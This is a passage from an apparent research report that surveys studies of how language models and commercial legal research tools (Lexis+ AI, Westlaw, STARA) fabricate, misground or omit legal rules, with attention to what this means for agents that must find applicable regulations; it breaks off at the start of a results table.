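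However, models can still give wrong answers when they are allowed to say they are unsure or to reject all the options. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data protection law and the GDPR, and told them they could answer "unsure". OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still had a fabrication rate of 24%, which includes real articles that were the wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), six language models chose a wrong holding in 38–86% of the questions where the correct option was "none of these".

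The models, the type of law and the prompts probably all contribute, but these studies vary all three at once, so they can't show how much each one matters. A better test would give the same current models matched questions about cases and statutes, each asked both directly and as a drafting task. It would also count real but wrong sections separately from invented ones.

### What changes when a model can search

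Closed-book results are most useful for predicting how an agent performs when it chooses not to search, and are a poor guide to its performance with search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without web search on 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was about 60% without web search and 30% with it. Those are averages over the four fields, so the rates for law alone may differ. Even with search, models often cited real sources that didn't support their claims.

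Search can also help a model check citations that someone else has written. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,300 short texts, mostly excerpts from real appeal briefs, after inserting errors into many of them. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors. It reliably caught nonexistent cases and caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

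The agent's F1 was 55.0%, which implies a precision of about 41%, so most of the citations it flagged were ones the researchers had listed as correct. Outside the test, it found several real citation errors in older briefs to state supreme courts. The agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and it failed in some cases because it lacked access to legal texts or page numbers. An agent like this starts from the citations already in a document, so even a perfect one would not notice that a brief, or a plan to ship a battery, leaves out a rule that applies.

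## Audits of commercial legal research tools

Many lawyers now look up the law with products that connect a language model to a legal database. The two dominant US sellers are LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Their products use retrieval-augmented generation, which should let them answer from the text of the law rather than from memory. In the best-known independent test, run in spring 2024, the most accurate product answered 65% of the questions correctly and with proper citations. Both companies have since rebuilt their products, and few of the test questions concerned the kind of rule that an agent has to find.

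### How the 2024 study worked

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products. Lexis+ AI had access to LexisNexis's collection of cases, codes, court rules and agency decisions. The other two were from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched cases, statutes and regulations, and appears to have run on OpenAI's GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI searched only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without search. They told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it less likely to decline to answer.

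The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them with an outside organisation on 22 March 2024, before running the test. This kept them from picking questions they already knew would cause errors. They had tried one question beforehand, and they later reworded 15 to make them clearer or fix mistakes. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers the hallucination rates by only one to four percentage points.

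Eighty questions were general, such as bar exam problems or a request for the four factors of fair use in copyright law. Seventy had answers that depended on place or date, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed on the point or had recently changed the law. Another 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from the owner of a solar panel. The last 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

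The researchers graded every answer by hand as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. An answer was accurate if it contained nothing false and cited suitable sources for its main claims. It was incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant, or gave correct information without citing a source for it. It was hallucinated if it contained any false statement, however minor, or cited a source that did not support the claim. A second person regraded 48 answers and chose the same label for 85% of them, so perhaps one label in seven is debatable. This matters little because the products differed so widely.

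### Hallucinated and incomplete answers

These results are from the journal version of the study and differ slightly from those in the 2024 preprint. The last row leaves out the incomplete answers.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% | 49% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 63% | 8% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |
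| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered more than three times as many questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it left many questions unanswered. When it did give a complete answer, that answer was about as likely to contain a hallucination as one from GPT-4.

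Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4 but gave three times as many incomplete answers. As a result, it was accurate slightly less often than GPT-4, which had no search, though the difference could be due to chance. Nearly half of its incomplete answers (23 of 51) were replies to the requests for simple facts, which matter little for legal compliance. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. Since one false statement was enough to fail an answer, the extra length probably explains some of why it hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI.

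Incomplete answers matter more for an agent than for a lawyer. When a tool finds nothing relevant, a lawyer knows to look elsewhere, but an agent might conclude that no rule applies and go ahead. On the false-premise questions, the researchers rightly counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, because there was nothing to find, but the same reply about the shop owner's battery sale would be an omission error.

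Some of the accurate answers may also have omitted applicable rules, because the researchers counted an incomplete answer as correct if everything in it was true. An answer about the battery sale that properly cited the federal shipping rule and the state's § 495-a but left out the city's § 20-610 would probably have counted as accurate. Lexis+ AI's 65% therefore includes any such incomplete answers, and the study doesn't report how often the tool found every applicable rule.

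### Why the tools made mistakes

Each product listed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could often work out roughly what had gone wrong, though they couldn't see which passages had reached the model. Many errors had more than one cause. Among Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, poor retrieval contributed to 47%, sources that did not apply to 38% and faulty reasoning to 28%. Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents but reasoned incorrectly from them. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause of its hallucinated answers, contributing to 61%, while poor retrieval contributed to 20%.

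One example of poor retrieval involved a bar exam question that asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit by the family of a plane crash victim. The answer depends on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, apparently because they shared those words with the question. Finding the right law requires first recognising that the question is about negligence.

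Lexis+ AI made the second kind of error on a question about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004. It described and cited a real case, but the case was about tax court deadlines, which come from a different statute, and had no bearing on the question.

Westlaw's tool found the right passage in a case about the online game *Second Life* but misread it. The tool answered that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created. The passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker, rather than a ruling by the court.

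Another Lexis+ AI error is closer to what an agent might face. The tool presented a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land as valid and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing its answer and left out any case that Westlaw flags as no longer good law. If so, the filter removed the citation that could have alerted readers that the rule was no longer valid.

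Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool each handled 16 of the 22 questions with false premises accurately, and GPT-4 handled 20. GPT-4 did far worse with false premises in the study by Dahl and colleagues, but the premises in that study were harder to spot. They included made-up dissents by judges, which sound plausible, whereas ten of the 22 here were as absurd as the stolen sunlight.

### The vendors' objections

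The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers should have tested AI-Assisted Research instead of Ask Practical Law AI, which was not meant for research into cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that the team had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times without success.

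Thomson Reuters had a point, because a tool that searches only practice guides will fail to answer many questions about cases and statutes, however good its model is. LawNext also noted that the first version quoted an executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations to "nearly zero" without explaining that the claim was about the product the researchers had not tested. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to that product, AI-Assisted Research, and they tested it in late May. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

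Thomson Reuters then disputed whether the study's questions were realistic. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, said internal tests had shown an accuracy of about 90%. Those tests used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study's rates were worse partly because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

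Dahn didn't say which types those were. They were most likely the questions with false premises, requests for simple facts, questions about how one old Supreme Court case treated another, and questions with irrelevant text added at the start. Without them, 120 questions remain. Westlaw's tool answered 49% of those accurately, compared with 42% of the full set, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 40%. Unusual question types therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 42% and 90%.

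The remaining questions may still have been harder than everyday ones, because half came from Supreme Court cases, splits between appeals courts or recent changes in the law. But the tool also hallucinated on 9 of the 20 questions that only asked for a well-established rule. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of these and GPT-4 on one. Stricter grading might explain much of the rest of the difference, since the study failed any answer that contained a false statement and the company may not have.

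*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can explain the discrepancy without knowing how the company built its test. This seems right, although it is not a neutral verdict, because two of the researchers, including Ho, also worked on the original study.

LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted it, that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April, after the tests. It also defended its advertised promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which it said meant that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in answer to every question. The promise rules out some fabricated authorities, but it doesn't rule out misgrounded answers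 or omissions.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often a typical user would see an error. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. The researchers tested whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising suggested, and the study clearly shows that it had not. The study is much weaker evidence about the error rate in ordinary use. Thomson Reuters' figure would be more relevant to that rate if outsiders could check it.

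Thomson Reuters also argued that inaccurate answers do limited harm because lawyers can usually identify them quickly using the listed references and Westlaw's other tools. This argument is reasonable for lawyers who check the answers, but it doesn't apply to omissions or to an agent that acts on an answer without checking it.

### How much of the test concerned regulations

None of the study's 15 types of question covered agency regulations. Seventy-two of the 202 questions were about particular cases or judges, or asked for a case to support some claim. Statutes came up often, because many disputes in the appeals courts are about what a statute means. But the question usually named the statute, so it did not test whether a tool could find it. One question, for example, was whether the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers in the four states of the Sixth Circuit to accommodate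 a disability that makes commuting difficult.

The ten questions about local court rules come closest to a regulatory test. Federal trial courts share a national set of procedural rules, but each district adds its own, and the researchers chose points where the two differ. One question asked how many days' notice a party in southern Indiana must give the other parties before serving a subpoena on someone outside the case. A tool that found only the national rule would miss the local one, much as an agent might find New York State's battery law but miss the city's.

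Lexis+ AI answered eight of the ten questions accurately and gave incomplete answers to the other two. GPT-4 answered four accurately and hallucinated on six. Westlaw's tool answered one accurately, gave incomplete answers to six and hallucinated on three. Ask Practical Law AI gave no accurate answers. With so few questions, Lexis+ AI's true accuracy on this kind of question could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, but its lead over Westlaw's tool is unlikely to be due to chance.

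Differences in coverage may explain that lead. LexisNexis listed rules among the sources for Lexis+ AI, while the sources Thomson Reuters listed for AI-Assisted Research were only cases, statutes, regulations and Westlaw's own notes on them. If court rules were missing from the Thomson Reuters collection, a better model would not have helped much. For the same reason, it is worth checking which local codes a legal database contains before connecting an agent to it.

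Even these ten questions named the court and the procedure, so they didn't test whether a product would detect that a local rule might exist.

### Evidence on newer versions

The 2024 rates are a poor guide to how the companies' current products perform. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The underlying models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4. Researchers still quote the 2024 rates, as Demir did in October 2026, partly because there are few newer independent figures.

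In February 2025, three law librarians compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI (LawNext, *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms*, 2025). They asked only three questions, too few to estimate an error rate, but answers to two of the questions had omissions.

One question was whether employees can sue under a California law on leave after a reproductive loss, which had been in force for about a year. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw found no explicit right to sue. Vincent AI concluded that employees can sue, citing a regulation that the other two had missed. The regulation was not specific to the leave law, and Mark Gediman, one of the librarians, admitted that he would not have found it himself. The panel didn't decide which conclusion was right. Still, an agent could easily miss this kind of rule, because it applies to a situation without mentioning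 it.

Another question was about the standard that California courts apply to appeals over class certification, the decision to let a lawsuit proceed on behalf of a group. All three products gave the right standard, but Lexis+ AI did not mention that a party must appeal immediately if the court refuses to certify the class. A reader who relied on its answer could lose the right to appeal. Magesh and colleagues would probably have graded this answer as accurate, since what it said was correct.

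A larger test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored within four points of each other, which suggests that specialist products had little advantage over a general chatbot by then. The test did not cover LexisNexis or Westlaw. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), an independent test, covers both, but only their separate tools for comparing the laws of many states.

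Other evidence comes from individual users. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. In April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. These reports show that newer versions still produced misgrounded answers, but not how often, because nobody counted the correct answers.

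The main published figures for CoCounsel Legal, the current Thomson Reuters product, come from the company. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test on 50 of the company's own tasks, each of which would take a lawyer about six hours. In one, the system receives an antitrust complaint and must research the law and write a memo on possible defences. CoCounsel Legal finished every task in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them.

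That result is impressive if the tasks are representative, and they are much closer to real work than the 2024 questions were. The attorneys also graded completeness, which could reveal omissions, but Alexander gives no completeness score or error rate. A memo can be better than the reference answer overall and still leave out a rule, and the 40% figure doesn't show how bad the weakest memos were.

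### What makes outside testing difficult

Restricted access is the first obstacle to auditing these tools. LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated queries, so Magesh and colleagues had to paste every question into a chat window by hand. Thomson Reuters offered AI-Assisted Research only to law firms when the study began, and newer companies such as Harvey restricted access even more.

Vendors can also stay out of a test or withdraw from it. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing from Vals AI's results. At least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). These vendors may have had innocent reasons, but if vendors tend to withdraw after poor scores, the published results will make the market look better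 than it is.

Law firms have access to the tools and know what their lawyers ask, but they have little reason to share what they learn. Guha and colleagues argue that firms treat test results as a commercial advantage because they compete for the same clients. The law firm Paul Weiss, for example, evaluated Harvey without publishing any figures. Academics publish their results, but they gain little credit for repeating an old test on a new version of a tool, and grading is slow and expensive because it requires legal training. Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of their data so that developers could not train their models on all of it.

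Vendors' accuracy figures are easier to obtain but can mislead. Guha and colleagues give the example of Paxton AI, a legal AI company that advertised over 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The only task in the test was to identify whether one case explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that count words and ignore their order score nearly perfectly on it.

Testing these tools on regulations would cost more than testing them on case law, because the right answer varies so much by place. Guha and colleagues use eviction as an example. State and local law both govern it, and both change, so a thorough test of a tool's answers might need to cover every county every year. A smaller test could sample counties at random and have a local lawyer list the rules that apply in each. If vendors allowed it, this test would give the first real estimate of how many local rules their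 products miss.

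## Tests on surveys of state and local law

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis also sell tools that answer one legal question for every state at once. These multi-jurisdiction surveys suit a test of omissions, because researchers can count how many provisions in the answer key a tool missed. In the main test, published in March 2026, Thomson Reuters' tool answered yes to most questions, and LexisNexis's missed 71% of the provisions. STARA, a tool built at Stanford University, did much better and also found 135 provisions that government attorneys had left out. There is almost no comparable evidence for city and county law.

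### How LaborBench was built

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program under a federal framework, so states handle the same issues differently. The US Department of Labor publishes about 200 pages of tables comparing the programs. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition, which had 86 tables, into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions and answers.

Hariri and Ho also rewrote 20 of the tables as yes/no questions. For example, one table listed only the states whose definition of an employer differs from the federal one. For each state, they asked whether the definition differs, and marked the correct answer as yes if the state was in the table and no if it wasn't. This makes grading easy, but any state that the attorneys wrongly left out of a table becomes a wrong "no" in the answer key.

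The legal texts came from StateCodes, the collection of state law that Hariri and Ho assembled. It contains 488 million words of statutes from all fifty states and 268 million words of regulations from 45 of them, as they stood in 2023. States publish their codes in many formats, and Hariri and Ho knew of no earlier collection that had organised them by section. StateCodes doesn't include city or county codes.

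Hariri and Ho then tested standard retrieval-augmented generation on the yes/no questions, using only the parts of StateCodes on unemployment insurance. For each question, the model received the sections containing the five best-matching passages. The researchers tried four search programs and five models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.

On average, retrieval raised recall from 0.52 to 0.81 but precision only from 0.45 to 0.57. F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.67, and the best combination of search program and model reached 0.69. So retrieval helped the models find provisions more than it helped them avoid reporting ones that didn't exist or didn't qualify.

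The models often answered incorrectly even when they had the right text. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand and found that the five retrieved sections included the relevant one 93% of the time. The models cited the right section only 73% of the time, and about a fifth of the answers that cited it were still wrong. Thirty answers is a small sample, and finding the right section was easier than usual because the search covered only one area of law.

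In another version of the test, the prompt told models to answer no if none of the five sections seemed relevant. None seemed relevant for almost a fifth of the questions. When the right answer to one of these questions was yes, the models gave it only 12% of the time.

### Two commercial tools with opposite failures

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA (Statutory Research Assistant), Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 of the yes/no questions. Westlaw AI here means Thomson Reuters' AI Jurisdictional Surveys, and Lexis+ AI means the survey function of LexisNexis's Protégé assistant. Neither is the product that Magesh and colleagues audited in 2024. The first row of the table is the average for Hariri and Ho's retrieval systems, although Afane and colleagues label it the best of them.

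| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

These scores imply that about 42% of the answers in the original key were yes. Westlaw AI answered yes to roughly three quarters of the questions, and Lexis+ AI to fewer than one in five. A tool that always answered no would have matched Westlaw AI's accuracy.

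Two of the topics illustrate the difference. The department lists 38 states that let a worker who had too little income in the standard period qualify based on a different period. Westlaw AI named 49 states, including 37 of the 38. Lexis+ AI named 19, including 15 of the 38. The department also lists 28 states that let employers make voluntary payments to lower their tax rate. Westlaw AI found 24 of these and wrongly added 16 others, while Lexis+ AI found only eight. For Tennessee, Westlaw AI described a 120-day deadline for such payments and cited a section that doesn't mention them.

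An agent about to act needs to know how often a tool is wrong when it reports that no provision exists. By the original key, a provision existed in about 36% of the cases where Lexis+ AI reported none, compared with about 16% for Westlaw AI and 11% for STARA. Westlaw AI seldom reported that there was no provision, so it rarely overlooked one. But when it did report a provision, it was right only half the time, so somebody would have to check most of the states in any survey it produced.

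Afane and colleagues report that both commercial tools did worse than always answering yes, which they say gives an F1 of 0.67. This comparison seems unfair to Westlaw AI, which scored 0.64. If 42% of the correct answers were yes, always answering yes would score about 0.59. It would score 0.67 if half were yes, which is roughly the share after the researchers corrected the answer key.

The test put Westlaw AI at a disadvantage because the product accepts only 300 characters per query. For a question about farm workers, the other tools received more than 1,500 characters explaining what counts as farm labour and what counts as a difference from federal law, while Westlaw AI received two short sentences. The limit is still a weakness of the product, since customers face it too. In another example in the paper, Westlaw AI's prompt is about a different topic from the prompt for the other tools.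 That may only be a mistake in the paper, but if it also happened in the test, the wrong prompt caused some of Westlaw AI's errors.

Lexis+ AI's omissions may be partly due to the number of states in a query. They aren't due to the query's length, because the tool accepts 5,000 characters. When the researchers repeated 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of fifty, half of the tool's answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. An agent that needs one state's law should probably ask about that state alone.

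### A worked example: food stamp debts

One question was whether a state's statutes let it recover food stamp overpayments by deducting them from the recipient's unemployment benefits. Federal law permits the deduction, but the question was about state provisions that authorise it.

Section 25-11-14 of Alabama's code lets the state "deduct and withhold" the debt from unemployment payments. STARA answered yes and cited that section. Westlaw AI also answered yes but added irrelevant references. Lexis+ AI left out Alabama and named only three states, all correctly.

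Alaska has no such provision, but Westlaw AI answered yes and cited four real provisions. The first allows deductions for child support, the second covers arrangements with other states, the third lets Alaska recover overpaid unemployment benefits, and the fourth is a regulation on collecting food stamp debts within the food stamp programme. Each shares some vocabulary with the question, but none authorises the deduction, so the answer was misgrounded. A reader would have had to look up all four provisions to find that out.

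STARA made a similar mistake for Michigan, where it treated a section on sharing information with the US Department of Agriculture as authority to deduct. It also answered yes for West Virginia, which the Labor Department had not listed. The researchers found that this answer was correct when they read § 21A-6-17 of the state's code, which authorises the deduction. Westlaw AI answered yes for 21 states that the department had not listed, and was wrong about 20 of them.

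Wrongly reporting that a rule exists usually does little harm when the rule is a ban or a duty, but it is more dangerous here because this rule grants a power. An agent at a benefits agency who relied on Westlaw AI could withhold money from unemployed people in 20 states without authority.

### How STARA searches a legal code

Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe how STARA works:

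1. A program splits the code into its smallest numbered units, then groups or divides them into passages of about 1,000 words.
2. It adds context to each passage: the headings above it, the definitions of any special terms, and the beginning or end of any sentence that runs across several units.
3. The user describes the provisions to look for, and a language model expands the description into detailed criteria.
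4. A keyword filter selects every passage that might be relevant, often several thousand.
5. A language model reads each selected passage separately, decides whether it meets the criteria and records its reasons.

The second step matters because many provisions make no sense alone. One paragraph of the US Code reads, in part, "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved". The requirement that the president report these savings to Congress appears only in the words that introduce the list, several lines earlier. When Surani and colleagues used STARA to find federal crimes, its precision was 0.76 without any of this context and 0.98 with all of it. Recall was at least 0.98 either way, perhaps because provisions that create crimes are easy to recognise.

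Standard retrieval passes a fixed number of passages to the model, so if the limit is five, a provision ranked sixth is left out. STARA has no such limit, but it takes about 3.3 hours of processing to survey fifty states on one question, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once. That is too slow for an agent to repeat before every sale, although the agent could run the survey once and store the results until the law changes.

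The filter in the fourth step can still exclude a relevant provision before it reaches any model. For LaborBench, the researchers wrote eight filters, each for a group of five question types. A passage got through if it contained a general term such as "unemployment" or "benefit" and a more specific one such as "nonprofit" or "voluntary payment". STARA missed 69 provisions, 24 of them in just two question types.

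One question was whether the state covers more nonprofit organisations than federal law requires, and the other was whether people can receive benefits while looking only for part-time work. States word these rules in many ways, and the keyword filters missed some wordings. STARA can run without a filter, at a higher cost. Surani and colleagues also tried searching by meaning instead of keywords, but this missed many relevant provisions when there were thousands to find.

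STARA also searched only statutes in this test, while the department's tables include rules found in regulations and official interpretations. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on part-time work exists only in such documents, so STARA could not have found it. This is a serious gap for an agent, because regulations contain many of the rules that govern everyday business, including the federal rule on shipping lithium batteries.

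### Provisions that the government's attorneys missed

STARA gave 181 false positives under the original key, meaning it answered yes where the key's answer was no. Afane and colleagues checked each one against the state's code and concluded that in 135 cases STARA was right and the Labor Department's tables were incomplete. They classed 44 of the remaining 46 as reasoning errors and two as citations to the wrong state's law. Many of the reasoning errors involved expired rules still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula that applies only to claims from before October 2000.

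The largest group of omissions concerned when a state may let people keep benefits it paid them by mistake. For California, the tables listed only financial hardship as a reason, but section 1375 of the state's unemployment code also covers people who were not at fault and could not fairly be made to repay, and people whose employer induced the overpayment. Michigan had nine omissions among its 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none. Afane and colleagues suggest that the attorneys overlooked provisions that used unusual terms or appeared in definitions and cross-references.

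The original key contained roughly 690 yes answers, so the tables included about 84% of the provisions that the department and STARA together found. Nobody rechecked the cases where both found nothing, so the attorneys' true recall could be lower, and STARA's corrected recall of 0.89 is probably too high.

Some of the 135 are also matters of judgement. One question was which states have programmes that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. The researchers counted Minnesota because it has a programme that works the same way under a different name. The department may have left it out on purpose.

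Daniel Ho helped develop STARA and co-wrote both LaborBench and this comparison. The researchers wrote STARA's filters for these questions, whereas customers of the commercial tools can't adjust the search that way. The researchers also corrected the answer key only for STARA's answers, because checking all 596 of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives would have taken too long. STARA's corrected accuracy of 0.92 is therefore not comparable with the other tools' accuracy.

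The researchers checked apparent false positives from all three tools on three of the questions. STARA was right in seven of nine, Lexis+ AI in three of eight and Westlaw AI in five of 47. If Westlaw AI found the department's omissions at the same rate throughout the test, correcting the answer key would raise Westlaw AI's precision from 0.50 to a little under 0.60. It would still be far behind STARA, so STARA's lead is probably real. It is unknown how much of that lead would remain in another area of law, with filters that someone else wrote.

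### Federal crimes and eviction law

Surani and colleagues had earlier used STARA to list the sections of the US Code that create crimes. The best existing list, from 2019, had 1,469. STARA found 99.8% of these and 514 more. A check of 50 random results suggested that 98% were correct.

The recall of 99.8% may overstate STARA's coverage because it was measured against the 2019 list, which was compiled by searching for common phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". STARA's filter also relies on keywords, so a crime defined in unusual language could be missing from both lists without lowering the recall.

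They gave the same task to three other tools and kept the best of three runs for each. Google's Gemini Deep Research had a recall of 0.14, Westlaw's survey tool 0.07 and OpenAI's Deep Research 0.04. The two Deep Research products write reports from web searches and were not designed to list 1,500 sections, so their recall on an ordinary question about one business act could be much higher. All three tools may also have improved since. Still, it is surprising that Westlaw's tool listed 121 sections that do not exist, since it had access to a legal database.

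LaborBench can't easily show whether a system failed to find a provision or failed to understand it, because the Labor Department doesn't publish citations for its tables. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* by drawing 6,853 yes/no questions from a database of eviction laws in which trained researchers had recorded both the answers and the relevant statutes. The questions cover more than fifty states and territories.

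The best search program put at least one relevant statute in its top ten results for just 65% of the questions, even though each search covered only the right state's statutes. It returned all of the listed statutes for 36%, though some of the listed statutes may not have been needed. Part of the difficulty was that the questions shared few words with the statutes. Results improved when a model first guessed what the rule might say and that guess was added to the search. For BM25, which matches words, this raised the share of questions with at least one relevant statute from 41% to 51%.

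GPT-4o mini answered 48% of the questions correctly without any statutes, 72% with the text the search found and 78% with the right statute. Perfect retrieval would have improved its accuracy by only about six points, and many of its remaining errors came from misreading or misapplying the law. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, so current models would probably make far fewer of these errors.

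Accuracy on yes/no questions can also make retrieval look better than it is. A model that retrieves the wrong statute, or none, can still guess right about half the time. An agent can't rely on such guesses, because it also needs to know what the rule requires, such as how many days' notice a landlord must give.

### City and county codes

Most research on local law tests whether a model can read an ordinance that someone has already found. The largest example is *The Costs of Housing Regulation* (Bartik, Gupta and Milo, 2026), which used language models to answer questions about zoning codes, the rules on what people may build and where, in more than 5,800 municipalities. Compared with an earlier study of Massachusetts by human researchers, the models answered 96% of yes/no questions correctly, and their numerical answers, such as minimum lot sizes, had a correlation of 0.87 with the human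 answers.

These are good results, especially since many codes were too long for the models to read whole and a search program had to pick out passages first. But the researchers chose the questions and supplied each town's code, so the study didn't test whether a model would find the right code by itself.

Smaller studies have a similar design. Xu's *Large Language Models and Quantifying the Regulatory Expenses of Affordable Housing* reports 85–95% accuracy in extracting housing rules from Californian zoning codes. *Supporting Energy Policy Research with Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on local rules about how far energy projects must be from buildings, property lines and other features. In 1–3% of cases, a model returned a rule that didn't exist, mostly by applying a real one to the wrong feature.

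Towns organise their codes differently, so finding the relevant part of a local code is harder than these accuracy figures suggest. *Zoning in American Cities* (2025), which covers 2,723 municipalities, notes that one town may put its zoning rules in a chapter called "Zoning" and another under "Streets, Sidewalks, and Public Property". A search limited to chapters with obvious titles would miss the second town's rules.

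Many local codes are also hard to obtain in bulk. Bartik and colleagues collected codes from three companies that publish them online, but found codes for only 25% of municipalities and 6% of townships. Most of the missing places are small. Surani and colleagues note that Lexis and Westlaw do not routinely include local codes, so a lawyer or an AI agent using either service may not be able to search them.

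Local law was largely missing from the collections that researchers use until Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) assembled the codes of 9,239 cities and counties in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*. They describe these as nearly all of the codes available to the public.

The closest thing to a measurement of recall on local law is a search of San Francisco's code and resolutions, which run to nearly 16 million words. Before a vote on reducing the number of city commissions, nobody had a complete list of them. Surani and colleagues used STARA to search the whole collection for commissions, with help from the city attorney's office. It found all 111 commissions already known from those texts and 33 more, with a precision of 0.94. The search took 20 minutes and cost less than a dollar in computing.

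Two city employees searched part of the same code by hand for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 known commissions and the other found 30. They might have found more with extra time, but the result suggests that even a city's employees can easily miss provisions in its code.

STARA's perfect recall in San Francisco may not carry over to the rules that an agent needs. The city attorney's office gave it a detailed definition of a commission, including synonyms such as "task force" and "working group". The bicycle shop's agent has no such definition, because it can't identify in advance what kinds of rules govern a battery sale. Extending STARA to other cities would also take work. The system covers the US Code, the Code of Federal Regulations and the statutes of all fifty states, but San Francisco's is the only municipal code it covers, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of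 RegLab, the Stanford group that runs it.

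## Tests of search agents on regulatory questions

Unlike STARA, a search agent has to work out what to look for. In November 2026, the best agent fully answered 56% of the questions in a demanding test on US law. Agents do much better when a question names a single statute, but they often fail to check the law when nobody mentions it.

### Legal Research Bench

Vals AI, the company behind VLAIR, had 15 practising attorneys write and review 413 questions on federal and state law. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Research Bench* that each question took about four hours of attorneys' time. They label 288 of the questions (70%) as depending on the meaning of a statute and 91 (22%) as depending on a framework of regulations. A question can have more than one label, and 262 depend at least partly on rules made by courts.

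The agent has tools to search the web, search court opinions, open web pages, query the documents it has saved and submit an answer. It has up to three hours per question. For each question, the attorneys wrote a checklist of everything a correct answer must contain, including the authorities it must cite. The checklists average about nine items. An answer passes only if it meets every item and its links lead to the sources it names.

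GPT-5.4 grades the answers. Its verdicts on whole answers matched the majority verdict of three attorneys 87% of the time, close to the attorneys' own rate of agreement (88%). Roughly one grade in eight is therefore debatable, so a perfect score is probably unattainable.

The latest scores on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) page are from 5 November and cover the benchmark's 208 private questions, 66 of which concern administrative and regulatory law.

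| | All questions | Administrative and regulatory | Cost per question | Time per question |
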